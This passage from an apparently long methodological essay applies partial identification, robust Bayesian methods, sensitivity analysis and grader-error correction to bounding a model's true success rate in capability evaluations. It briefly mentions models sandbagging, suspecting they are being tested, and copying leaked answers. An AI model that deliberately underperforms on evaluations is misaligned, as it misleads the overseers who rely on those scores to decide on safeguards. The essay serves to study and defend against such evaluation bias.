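Manski's simplest bounds deal with missing outcomes, like the missing results in Gustafson's HIV survey. Suppose the evaluators have 1,000 runs with 400 recorded passes, and they distrust 150 of the results. In 100 of the recorded failures, the test machine crashed before the model finished, and in 50 of the recorded passes, the model may have copied a leaked answer. That leaves 350 trusted passes and 500 trusted failures. If the trusted results are right, the model's success rate on these runs is between 0.35 and 0.50. The lower bound counts all 150 distrusted runs as failures, and the upper bound counts them all as passes.

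In general, the lower bound is the pass rate among the trusted runs times their share of all runs, and the upper bound adds the share of distrusted runs. The range is therefore always as wide as the share of distrusted runs, here 15%. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives the same formula for patients whose outcome under a different treatment is unknown. The formula holds whatever the reason for the distrust, so it also works for runs in which the model seems to have suspected a test.

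Many evaluators would drop the 150 runs and report 350 out of 850, or 41%. As in the survey, this assumes that the missing results resemble the rest, which may be false if, for example, the machine crashes mostly on long, hard tasks. METR's two time-horizon estimates, one with cheating scored as failure and one with it scored as success, follow the same idea as Manski's bounds.

Such bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict people's answers under several conditions, including one that supplies only demographic information. The models sometimes gave no valid answer, so the benchmark allowed each missing prediction to be anything from perfectly right to completely wrong. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the bounds still showed which condition gave better predictions in the sample. Only 102 comparisons had a clear result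 after the calculation also allowed for sampling error among the 430 participants. Sampling error therefore left more comparisons unresolved than the missing predictions did, and more participants would reduce it.

### Limits on suppression and false passes

A crash is easy to spot, but a run that failed because of a mediocre prompt looks like any other failure. If the evaluators can't tell which results are wrong, they may still be able to defend a limit on how many are. Suppose they are confident that the evaluation records at most 30% of would-be passes as failures and at most 10% of would-be failures as passes. Then s is between 0 and 0.3, and f is between 0 and 0.1.

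With q = 0.40, the formula θ = (q − f)/(1 − s − f) gives these values at the four corners:

| | f = 0 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| s = 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A higher s raises θ because it makes the denominator smaller. A higher f lowers θ because it subtracts the same amount from the numerator and denominator of a fraction below 1. So θ is highest with the most suppression and no false passes, at 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. It is lowest with no suppression and the most false passes, at 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33. In 1,000 runs, the upper bound corresponds to 571 would-be passes, of which 171 were recorded as failures. The lower bound corresponds to 333 would-be passes, plus 67 failures recorded as passes.

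*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives the same bounds for a different problem, in which language models label texts as, say, toxic or harmless and a researcher wants to know the true share of toxic texts. It proves that the bounds are *sharp* for yes-or-no results: every value in the range is possible, so narrowing it requires more information. The result allows the errors to depend on one another in any way, which matters because language models share training data and may make the same mistakes.

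The range from 0.33 to 0.57 includes values on both sides of 0.50, so these assumptions don't settle whether the developer owes the safeguards.

### How each assumption narrows the range

The next table adds one assumption at a time to the running example. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Added assumption | Possible values of θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Would-be passes are at least as likely as would-be failures to count as passes | 0 to 1 |
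| f is at most 0.1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| s is at most 0.3 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| s is at least 0.1 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| At most 10% of all results are wrong | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| s is exactly 0.15 and f exactly 0.05 | 0.44 |

The plausible assumption in the second row, that a good run is at least as likely as a bad one to count as a pass, does not narrow the bounds. It allows the two probabilities to be equal, in which case the score contains no information about the model. Chen and colleagues show that several more elaborate versions of the assumption fail for the same reason. They also prove that larger samples don't help. Without an assumption that separates good runs from bad ones, any method that always reports an interval and is right 95% of the time must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

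The limits on f and s largely determine the range for θ. If the evaluators checked the grader and found that it rejected a tenth of correct solutions, s would be at least 0.1 and the lower end would rise a little. A limit on the total number of wrong results lowers the upper end. For θ to exceed 0.50, more than 500 of the 1,000 runs must be would-be passes. Only 400 runs count as passes, so the evaluation must have misrecorded more than 100 of the others. If at most 100 results are wrong, θ can't exceed 0.50 and the evaluators can postpone the safeguards.

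Evaluators can sometimes narrow the range by making better use of results they already have. If three language models grade every run, a vote count leaves out which graders agreed, even though some may be more reliable than others. In a test on toxic text with three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's error limits instead of a vote count. In a capability evaluation, this would help only with grading errors. Even when all three graders correctly mark a run as failed, their grades don't show whether it would have succeeded with a better prompt.

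### Computing bounds when there is no formula

With two error rates and a yes-or-no result, the bounds are easy to find by hand. Under more complicated assumptions, there may be no formula for them. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) computes the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints.

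In the running example, the unknowns are the shares of four kinds of run: would-be passes recorded as passes, would-be passes recorded as failures, would-be failures recorded as failures, and would-be failures recorded as passes. No share can be negative. The two kinds recorded as passes must add up to 0.40, and the two recorded as failures to 0.60. The limit on s means that at most 0.3 of all would-be passes can be recorded as failures, and the limit on f similarly restricts the fraction of would-be failures recorded as passes. The program computes the largest and smallest total share of would-be passes that satisfy these constraints, which are again 0.57 and 0.33.

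The method becomes useful when the grader gives marks. Finkelstein and colleagues work through an example in which the true and recorded values both run from 0 to 5 and the analyst wants the average true value. They consider three assumptions: that at most 1% of records are off by more than two points, that small errors are more likely than large ones, and that errors of the same size are equally likely in either direction. Each takes a line or two in the program. The analyst can remove an assumption and rerun the program to see how much that assumption narrows the bounds. The bounds are sharp if the target and all the constraints are linear. For some nonlinear models, Finkelstein and colleagues offer outer bounds, which are sure to contain the sharp range but may be wider.

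The marks can also show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose good runs earn at least 0.7 marks on average, bad runs earn at most 0.1, and the overall average is 0.40. Judging by that average alone, the share of good runs is between 0.33 and 0.57. But if every run earned exactly 0.40, no mixture of good and bad runs could fit, so at least one of the limits must be false. Chen and colleagues give a general method for using the whole distribution of marks in this way.

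### One prior for the pass rate, every prior for the bias

The bounds so far take q as known, but with only 400 runs, the evaluators also have to allow for sampling error. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, do this with a Bayesian analysis that doesn't require choosing a prior on the bias. They use a single prior for the identified part, because the data will revise it, and the set of all possible priors for the part that the data never revise.

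In the running example, the evaluators could start with a uniform prior on q and update it on the 400 runs. They then allow every prior on s and f given q that keeps s and f within their limits of 0.3 and 0.1. One such prior might put all its probability on s being 0.3, and another might spread it evenly over the allowed values. Each prior gives its own posterior for θ.

Simulation gives the smallest and largest posterior means of θ that any allowed prior could produce, without calculating the posterior for each prior. The computer draws a value of q from its posterior, calculates the lowest θ for that value, (q − 0.1)/0.9, and the highest, q/0.7, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the lowest values, 0.33, is the smallest possible posterior mean, and the average of the highest values, 0.57, is the largest. As evaluation runs accumulate, this range of posterior means converges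 to the identified set.

The method also gives a *robust credible region*, an interval that contains at least, say, 95% of the posterior probability under every allowed prior. The evaluators find it by taking the shortest interval that contains the entire range of θ for at least 95% of the draws of q. Here it runs from about 0.28 to 0.64.

Evaluators can bound the probability of any particular claim in the same way. Under every allowed prior, the probability that θ exceeds 0.30 is at least 89%, so they can report that claim without defending any one prior on the bias. The probability that θ exceeds 0.50, however, ranges from almost 0% to 98%, depending on the prior.

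An identified set can have gaps, though the one in the running example has none. *SVARs with breaks* (Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa, 2024) studies economic models in which the set may consist of a few isolated points. Giacomini and Kitagawa's method then fills in the gaps and so includes values that the data rule out.

### Covering θ and covering its whole range

A 95% interval can be built to contain the true θ in 95% of repeated evaluations, or to contain the whole identified set in 95% of them. The second guarantee is stricter, because an interval that contains the whole set also contains θ.

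The estimated set from 400 runs is 0.33 to 0.57, and both ends rise and fall with the observed pass rate. An interval that covers the whole set must extend far enough at both ends, so the evaluators extend the pass rate by the usual 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives about 0.28 to 0.64. A shorter interval is enough to cover θ alone. If θ is at the upper end of the set, only an unusually low pass rate can make the interval miss it, because the lower end is too far away to matter. Since only one kind of error is possible, 1.645 standard errors are enough, and the interval shrinks to about 0.29 to 0.63. It contains any given value in the set at least 95% of the time, but it contains the whole set only about 90% of the time.

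The developer's promise concerns the true success rate, so the shorter interval is enough. Evaluators who want to report every success rate their assumptions allow need the longer one. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, in large samples and under some technical conditions, their robust region covers the whole identified set with the stated frequency. An ordinary Bayesian interval generally doesn't guarantee coverage of either the true success rate or the set. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) recommends building the interval for the identified set, because that interval covers the parameter at least as often as it covers the set.

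### Measuring what the prior contributed

Evaluators who have a preferred prior can calculate both intervals and compare them. Giacomini and Kitagawa measure the prior's contribution as 1 minus the width of the ordinary credible interval divided by the width of the robust one. With no false passes and unlimited runs, the Beta(1, 19) prior on suppression gave an interval of 0.40 to 0.47. Assuming only that there are no false passes gives 0.40 to 1, so the prior accounts for 88% of the apparent precision.

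With s limited to 0.3 and f to 0.1, the prior has less effect on the width of the interval. If the evaluator spreads belief evenly over s and f within these limits, the 95% interval for θ with unlimited runs is about 0.35 to 0.54. This is only about 20% narrower than the range of 0.33 to 0.57 that holds for any prior within the limits. But the prior can matter much more for a particular question. The even prior gives a 17% chance that θ exceeds 0.50, while other priors within the limits give anything from 0% to 100%.

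We can measure how much an assumption contributes with a similar ratio, the share of the range's width that it removes. Adding the limit of 0.3 on suppression to the limit on false passes narrows the range from 0.33–1 to 0.33–0.57, which removes 64% of the width.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, warn against judging identification only by whether the posterior differs from the prior, because indirect learning can change beliefs about a quantity that the data don't identify. A better sign of weak identification is that the posterior changes a lot when the prior does.

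### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A range of 0.33 to 0.57 may not be very helpful to a developer who needs to decide about safeguards. Manski's bounds are cautious by design, and in the simulations in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) they almost always contained the true effect but were conservative. An analyst who always reports the widest defensible range will rarely be wrong, but the range may often be too wide to be useful.

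The usual reply is that the width of the bounds measures what the assumptions leave open. Anyone who reports a narrower range from the same scores must have made a further assumption, stated or not. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore prefer bounds based on assumptions that analysts can justify to exact answers based on dubious ones. I find this partly persuasive, because evaluators can at least see from a wide range which assumption they should try to support with evidence.

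Bounds can also be narrow. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to the effect of monetary policy on economic output. When they assumed only the direction of certain effects, standard Bayesian results depended largely on the prior. Adding assumptions that certain effects were exactly zero narrowed the range and made the prior matter less. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) modeled the oil market with a much richer set of assumptions, including some about particular historical episodes, and their conclusions broadly held whatever the prior.

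A stronger version of the objection is that nobody really believes all the priors in the set. One of them puts all its weight on s being exactly 0.3 and f exactly 0, which an evaluator may well find absurd. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that both a single prior and the set of all priors often misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose a set of priors in between. One simple version, which the 2021 review also describes, gives most of the weight to a favourite prior and allows any prior for the rest. If the evaluator gives 90% to the even prior within the limits and 10% to any other, the chance that θ exceeds 0.50 is between 15% and 25% with unlimited runs. That range is much easier to use than 0% to 100%, but she has to defend the 90%, and she can't use the scores to do so.

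The limits on s and f also need to be justified. The range of 0.33 to 0.57 holds for any prior inside those limits, but if the evaluation actually misses half of the true passes and produces no false ones, θ is 0.80, which is outside the range. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning from the economists Koopmans and Reiersol against choosing a model just because it gives an answer. Evaluators can be tempted to choose limits for the same reason. If an evaluator sets the limit on suppression at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the range ends at exactly 0.50 and the developer is no longer required to provide the safeguards.

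## Methods of sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis recomputes a conclusion under different assumptions about the bias. It lets readers see that the developer's obligation depends on whether the evaluator chooses a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 on suppression, although it can't stop the evaluator from preferring 0.2. Most of the methods come from epidemiology and economics, where researchers often can't run an experiment and have to work with flawed records. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) uses the same measurement equation. There, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis is the share who are ill and correctly recorded plus the share who are healthy but wrongly recorded as ill.

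### A grid of bias values

The simplest analysis is to pick one value for each bias parameter and solve for θ. With s = 0.20 and f = 0.05, a pass rate of 0.40 gives θ = 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) calls this a simple bias analysis. This method treats the bias as known, which is rarely true, so analysts usually repeat the calculation for many pairs of values and report all the results.

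| Suppression rate s | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 | f = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The evaluator needs only the pass rate and a list of values to try for f and s. She should leave out any pair with f above 0.40 or s above 0.60, because no true success rate could produce the score with those values.

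A grid doesn't show which of its cells are likely, a drawback that *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* also points out. Six of the 20 cells are above 0.50, and a reader might mistake that share for a 30% chance that the developer is required to provide the safeguards. Adding a row for s = 0.5 would raise that share to 10 of 24 cells, or 42%, without any new evidence.

An evaluator who corrects for several causes of bias one at a time must also correct them in the right order. Suppose leaked answers turn a tenth of would-be failures into correct answers, and a strict grader then rejects a tenth of all correct answers. The grading errors came last, so she should undo them first, which raises the observed score from 0.40 to 0.44, and then remove the effect of the leaked answers, which gives a θ of 0.38. The opposite order would give 0.37. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis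 of multiple biases in causal inference* describes correcting biases in the reverse of the order in which they occurred, but prefers to model them all at once, since the right order is often unclear.

### A grid of scoring rules

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed varying the analyst's own choices. An economist estimating the effect of one variable on another can usually include many further variables. In the simplest form of Leamer's *extreme bounds analysis*, she estimates the effect with every permitted combination of these variables and reports the smallest and largest estimates. If one is positive and the other negative, the finding is fragile.

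Evaluators could do the same with scoring rules. In the earlier case of 1,000 runs with 400 passes, 100 of the failures were crashes and 50 of the passes may have come from leaked answers. Evaluators could count the crashes as failures or drop them, and they could keep the suspect passes, count them as failures or drop them. The six combinations give pass rates from 0.35 to 0.44. All are below the 0.50 threshold, so the choice among these rules doesn't affect whether the developer owes the safeguards.

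That is reassuring only about the choices on the list. All six analyses assume that a completed run marked as a failure was a real failure, so none allows for a poor prompt. The method can also be too strict, because one implausible combination is enough to make a finding look fragile. Clive Granger and Harald Uhlig refined it in 1990 by leaving out regressions that fit the data badly. This wouldn't help with s and f, because every possible pair fits the scores equally well.

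### The tipping point

An evaluator can avoid choosing values for s by working backwards from the threshold, τ (tau). Setting θ equal to τ in the measurement equation gives

q = τ(1 − s) + (1 − τ)f,

and solving for s gives the tipping point,

s* = 1 − f − (q − f)/τ.

With q = 0.40 and τ = 0.50, the tipping-point formula simplifies to s* = 0.20 + f, which gives 0.20 if there are no false passes and 0.30 if f = 0.1. The gap between s and f is again 0.20, and the line passes through the two grid cells that equal exactly 0.50.

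These figures treat the pass rate as exact. With 400 runs, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.45, so if there are no false passes, suppression of 0.10 is enough for the interval for θ to reach 0.50. With 40,000 runs, suppression would have to be 0.19. An evaluator who wants to be confident that the model is below the threshold should report the smaller figure.

The tipping point requires no range or prior, but it doesn't show whether the bias is that large. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that using a number like this usually requires judging directly how large the bias could be. For example, suppression of 0.20 might be hard to believe for a well-tested set of arithmetic questions but easy to believe for a new set of long programming tasks.

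### Robustness values and benchmarks

Researchers who study cause and effect report a similar number. When they can't assign people to a treatment at random, they have to worry about *confounders*, unmeasured factors linked to both the treatment and the outcome. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) uses a study of Darfur, in Sudan, where people injured in attacks on their villages tended to favour peace more. Living in the centre of a village could be a confounder, because people there may have been more likely to be hurt and may have had different attitudes anyway.

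Living in the centre could explain the result only if it was linked to both injury and attitudes, because the bias is the product of the two links. Cinelli and Hazlett measure each link by the share of variation it explains after accounting for the measured factors. Their *robustness value* is the strength that both links would need to overturn the conclusion. If both are weaker, the confounder can't account for the effect. Researchers can calculate the value from ordinary regression output, and Cinelli and Hazlett want them to report it in every table of results.

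For a capability test, the equivalent would be the smallest limit on both s and f that still allows θ to reach 0.50. That limit is 0.20, the same as the tipping point with no false passes, because false passes only lower θ. Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, propose a general version that measures the smallest total violation of a set of assumptions. Evaluators could total the violations by counting misrecorded runs, and θ could reach 0.50 if 10% of all runs were misrecorded.

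Such numbers are easier to judge when compared with a measured bias. In Darfur, the attackers targeted women for sexual violence but otherwise knew almost nothing about whom they would hit. A researcher can therefore argue that no unmeasured factor within a village is linked to injury as strongly as gender is. Cinelli and Hazlett show how to calculate the most bias a confounder as strong as gender could cause.

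In capability tests, refusals could serve as a benchmark for unmeasured bias. In 1,000 runs with no false passes, 100 suppressed passes would bring θ to the threshold of 0.50. If 60 runs ended in a refusal and the model could have passed all of them, other causes would need to suppress only 40 more passes. An unmeasured bias two thirds as large as the bias from refusals would then be enough to reach the threshold. Stated this way, the result may sound more worrying than a tipping point of 0.20.

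But the size of a measured bias may be a poor guide to the size of an unmeasured one. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a common warning that there is no inherent reason to expect the first to reveal the second. For example, refusals are easy to count, but wrong answers produced by sandbagging look like any other wrong answers. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that "relative importance" has several reasonable definitions, each leading to a different robustness check. Cinelli and Hazlett also warn against informally comparing an unmeasured confounder with the raw statistics of measured factors, because the confounder distorts those statistics too.

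### Relaxing the assumption of zero bias

Reading a 40% pass rate as a 40% success rate assumes that the evaluation has no bias, which is a very strong assumption. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (Greenland, 2009) argues that conventional analyses of this kind amount to using a prior that puts all its probability on zero bias, which nobody believes. It proposes keeping zero as the most plausible value but spreading the prior around it. The calculation then includes a penalty that grows as the assumed bias moves away from zero.

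The running example is easiest in odds, which keep θ between 0 and 1. Let b be the log-odds of the pass rate minus the log-odds of θ, with a normal prior centred on zero. Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that the recorded odds of passing are within a factor of two of the true odds. The prior variance is then (ln 2/1.96)², or about 0.125, and the penalty is b²/0.125, or 8b².

With 400 runs, the 95% interval for θ is 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 under zero bias. The probability that θ exceeds 0.50 is about 14%. If the analyst is sure of the bias only to within a factor of four, the interval is 0.14 to 0.73 and the probability is 29%.

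Greenland suggests judging such a prior by converting it into imaginary data. The prior for a factor of two contains about as much information as 32 trials with 16 successes, and the prior for a factor of four about as much as 8 trials. An evaluator with almost no evidence about the bias should therefore prefer the wider prior.

Greenland's own example is a study of sudden infant death syndrome. Mothers recalled taking antibiotics during pregnancy for 173 of 775 babies who died and 134 of 797 who did not. The odds of reported antibiotic use were 1.42 times as high among mothers of the babies who died, with a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.83. The interval excludes 1, which suggests a link, but it assumes perfect recall, and mothers sometimes misremember. When Greenland used priors that allowed for recall errors, the interval became 0.37 to 3.42. He had assumed a range of 0.25 to 4 before seeing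 the data, so the study had added very little information.

A prior centred on zero treats overstated and understated ability as equally likely. If the evaluator suspects that suppression is more common than false passes, she should move the centre towards understated ability.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

Probabilistic bias analysis gives each bias parameter its own prior and combines them by simulation. For a pass rate, the steps are:

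1. Draw a suppression rate and a false-pass rate from their priors.
2. Draw a pass rate from a distribution around the observed one, to allow for sampling error.
3. Calculate θ = (q − f)/(1 − s − f) from these three values.
4. Discard the draw if θ is below 0 or above 1, and keep count of the discards.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times. Then report the median, the middle 95% of the results, the share above the threshold and the share discarded.

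Suppose the evaluator uses a Beta(4, 16) prior for s, which averages 0.20, and a Beta(1, 19) prior for f, which averages 0.05. With 400 runs, the median θ is about 0.46, the middle 95% of results run from 0.33 to 0.65, and she has to discard almost none. About 31% of the results are above 0.50. That share would have been 47% if she had assumed no false passes, so allowing for even a small f changes it considerably.

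She also has to decide whether to draw s and f independently, since they may be correlated. A lenient grader, for example, lowers s and raises f. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues note that the priors can include such correlations.

Goldstein and colleagues used this kind of simulation to estimate how many patients at a US health centre had hepatitis C. The records showed confirmed infections in 1.2% of 3,773 patients, but 5 of 341 tested patients without a recorded diagnosis (1.5%) were also infected. Because nearly all patients had no recorded diagnosis, this rate implies about as many missed cases as known ones. After 1,000 simulations, the estimate was 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.8%. Goldstein and colleagues call this a sensitivity analysis and not a true correction, because the simulated scenarios aren't all equally plausible.

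### How simulation differs from Bayesian updating

A full Bayesian analysis also uses the score to weight the draws. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited runs, is sure there were no false passes and treats all values of s as equally likely. The simulation discards the 40% of draws with s above 0.6 and counts the rest equally, which gives a 67% probability that θ exceeds 0.50. The earlier Bayesian calculation gave 76% because it put more weight on larger values of s.

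With narrower priors, the two methods nearly agree. For Beta(4, 16), the simulation gives 46% and the Bayesian analysis gives 50%. For Beta(1, 19), they give 1% and 2%. The methods differ most when the score rules out much of the prior, so evaluators should report how many draws they discard. If they discard 40%, their result no longer reflects the original prior. Greenland warns that this kind of simulation assumes the data contain no information about the bias parameters, and the discards show that this assumption is false.

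*Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random* (Kawabata, Major-Smith et al., 2024) compared the two methods on simulated health data with many missing outcomes. They performed equally well when the prior was reasonably accurate and precise. With a very vague prior, only the Bayesian analysis removed most of the bias, and the simpler method did no better than methods that ignored the bias. With a similarly vague prior, Bayesian updating probably won't remove most of the bias from a capability evaluation, because a single pass rate contains much less information about the bias than a detailed health study does.

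The simpler method remains popular because it is easier to program and explain. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* used it to estimate uncounted infections, partly because it required fewer assumptions. Goldstein and colleagues tried a compromise in a second analysis, which compared infection rates between racial groups. They weighted each simulated result by how well its model fitted the data, which changed the estimated ratio only from 1.03 to 1.04.

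### Choosing ranges to get the wanted answer

*Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* describes its own probabilistic analysis of a medical trial as "largely subjective". An analyst can abuse these methods by choosing which values to try. In the running example, a developer and a critic can both call their results robust even though the developer gets a θ of at most 0.47, by trying only values of s and f up to 0.15, and the critic gets a θ of at least 0.52, by trying s from 0.25 to 0.50 and f up to 0.02.

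Evaluators can fix the ranges before the first run, as they can with a prior. This is less useful against a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards. A lower assumed suppression rate always gives a lower estimate of θ, so the developer can choose a low range in advance without knowing the score.

Outside evidence is a better constraint on bias estimates. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, a paper on combining medical studies of uneven quality, proposes that these estimates should ideally come from empirical research. Where there is none, assessors check each study for a list of possible flaws, then mark a likely range for each bias on a scale. AI evaluators could give this task to people with no stake in the result, so that the ranges, though still opinions, would not come from the developer.

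The most effective reply is to publish the whole grid, since readers then don't have to accept anyone's range. A reader who believes s is 0.3 and f is 0.05 can look up the answer, 0.54. The tipping point is even harder to manipulate, because s* = 0.20 + f doesn't depend on a range for s. For a probabilistic analysis, evaluators can publish the code so that readers can try their own priors. They can also report results for a set of priors, which *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model* suggests as a first, coarse step. These methods don't show how large the bias is, but they make disagreement about it visible.

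Analysts who skip these methods rarely use better ones. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it. Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only four of 64 political science papers that drew causal conclusions without a randomized experiment. Greenland objects to discussing errors only in words, because readers' intuitions stay anchored to the result that assumes no error. An evaluator who reports the raw score as capability, without choosing a range for the bias, is in effect assuming that the bias is zero.

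### The methods compared

The table applies each method to a pass rate of 40% and a threshold of 50%. The relaxation prior and the probabilistic analysis assume 400 runs, and the Bayesian analysis assumes unlimited runs and no false passes.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Values of s and f to try | θ from 0.29 to 0.67 | Doesn't show which values are likely |
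| Extreme bounds | A list of defensible scoring rules | Pass rates from 0.35 to 0.44 | Misses any bias that all the rules share |
| Tipping point | A threshold and a value of f | s* = 0.20 + f | Doesn't show whether the bias is that large |
| Benchmark | A bias that somebody has measured | After 60 lost to refusals, 40 more lost passes per 1,000 runs reach the threshold | Unmeasured biases may be much larger |
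| Relaxation prior | A plausible size for the bias, in either direction | θ from 0.24 to 0.58, with a 14% chance of exceeding 0.50 | Treats both directions as equally likely |
| Probabilistic bias analysis | Priors for s and f | θ from 0.33 to 0.65, with 31% of draws above 0.50 | Counts all surviving draws equally |
| Full Bayesian analysis | Priors for s and θ | A 2%, 50% or 76% chance of exceeding 0.50, depending on the prior for s | The prior can decide the answer |

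## Extra data that measure the bias

Sensitivity analysis shows how much bias it would take to change a conclusion, but not how much bias there is. Evaluators can measure some biases by collecting a different kind of data. If they suspect the grader, they can ask experts to re-mark some of its decisions, and if they suspect the wording of the questions, they can reword them and compare the scores. Each of these measurements gives information about only one cause of bias.

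### Correcting for grader error

Grading errors are the easiest to measure because the model's solutions still exist after the test, so experts can mark them again. Their verdicts give two rates. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of correct solutions that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect solutions that it fails. Both terms come from medicine, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review how it works. For a pass rate, it reads

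share of correct solutions = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the earlier formula for θ, with 1 − sensitivity in place of s and 1 − specificity in place of f. Unlike s and f, these rates cover only grading errors, so the result is the share of runs in which the model submitted a correct solution. That share may still be far from what the model could have done.

Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. In 1,000 runs, the model submitted about 412 correct solutions, of which the grader rejected 41, and about 588 incorrect ones, of which it accepted 29. The grader misjudged about 70 runs, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the correction raises the score by only about one percentage point.

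The evaluators know the sensitivity and specificity only from the solutions that the experts checked, and this adds uncertainty to the result. Write α for the sensitivity, β for the specificity and p for the corrected share. If the evaluation has n runs and the experts checked m correct and r incorrect solutions, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + α(1 − α)p²/m + β(1 − β)(1 − p)²/r] / (α + β − 1)².

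Running the model more often shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires the experts to check more solutions. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for the share of correct solutions, assuming the check gives 0.90 and 0.95 each time.

| Solutions checked | 400 runs | 40,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 correct, 20 incorrect | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| 200 correct, 200 incorrect | 0.35 to 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
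| Error rates known exactly | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.42 |

With the smallest check, the upper end stays just above 0.50 even after 40,000 runs. An evaluator with that check and 400 runs would gain much more from paying for more expert marking than from paying for more runs.

Edwards and colleagues' own example shows how imprecise a correction can be when it relies on a small check. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. In a separate study, a rapid test of this kind detected HIV in 208 of 221 people who had it and gave a false positive for one of 32 people who did not. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 32 people without HIV. If none of them had tested positive, the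 corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

A share cannot be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested the usual methods on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional confidence intervals, including the one from Rogan and Gladen's formula, contained the true value much less often than they should. Most of these intervals treat the error rates as known. A Bayesian method that took its prior for the error rates from validation data performed as intended, as did a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel. The intervals in the table are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, especially in the first row.

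### Error rates measured on a different model

A validation study is useful only if its error rates also hold for the runs that evaluators want to correct. Epidemiologists call such rates *transportable*. Edwards and colleagues suspect that the lack of suitable error rates is the largest barrier to using the correction.

In AI evaluation, there is good reason to doubt that a grader's error rates carry over from one model to the next. Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted only solutions that used a particular function name. Such a grader has higher sensitivity for a model that writes code in the expected way than for one that solves the same problems differently. Suppose the evaluators measured a sensitivity of 0.90 on last year's model, but it is 0.75 for the new model. The corrected share is then 0.35/0.70 = 0.50, not 0.41. Specificity can change too. If the new model's wrong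 answers look more convincing and specificity falls to 0.85 while sensitivity stays at 0.90, the corrected share is 0.33.

Such changes are hard to detect from the scores alone. Whatever the model can do, its pass rate must lie between 1 − specificity and the sensitivity, here between 0.05 and 0.90. A pass rate outside that range would show that the error rates are wrong for this model, but 0.40 is well inside it. Comparisons between models have the same problem. If two models both pass 40% of their runs and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for one and 0.75 for the other, their rates of correct solutions differ by nine percentage points. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates separately in each group when they may differ, which here means for each model.

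The safest approach is for experts to re-mark a random sample of the new model's own runs, so that the error rates come from the same solutions whose scores the evaluators want to correct. Experts have to repeat this for every new model, which is expensive. Most evaluators wanted an automatic grader to avoid that expense.

### Language models as graders

Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader, or *judge*, because it can mark open-ended answers that a fixed test can't. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) study how to combine a few human labels with many from a judge. People and the judge both label a small sample of the evaluated model's responses, and only the judge labels a much larger one. The researchers then use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that would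 make all of these labels most probable.

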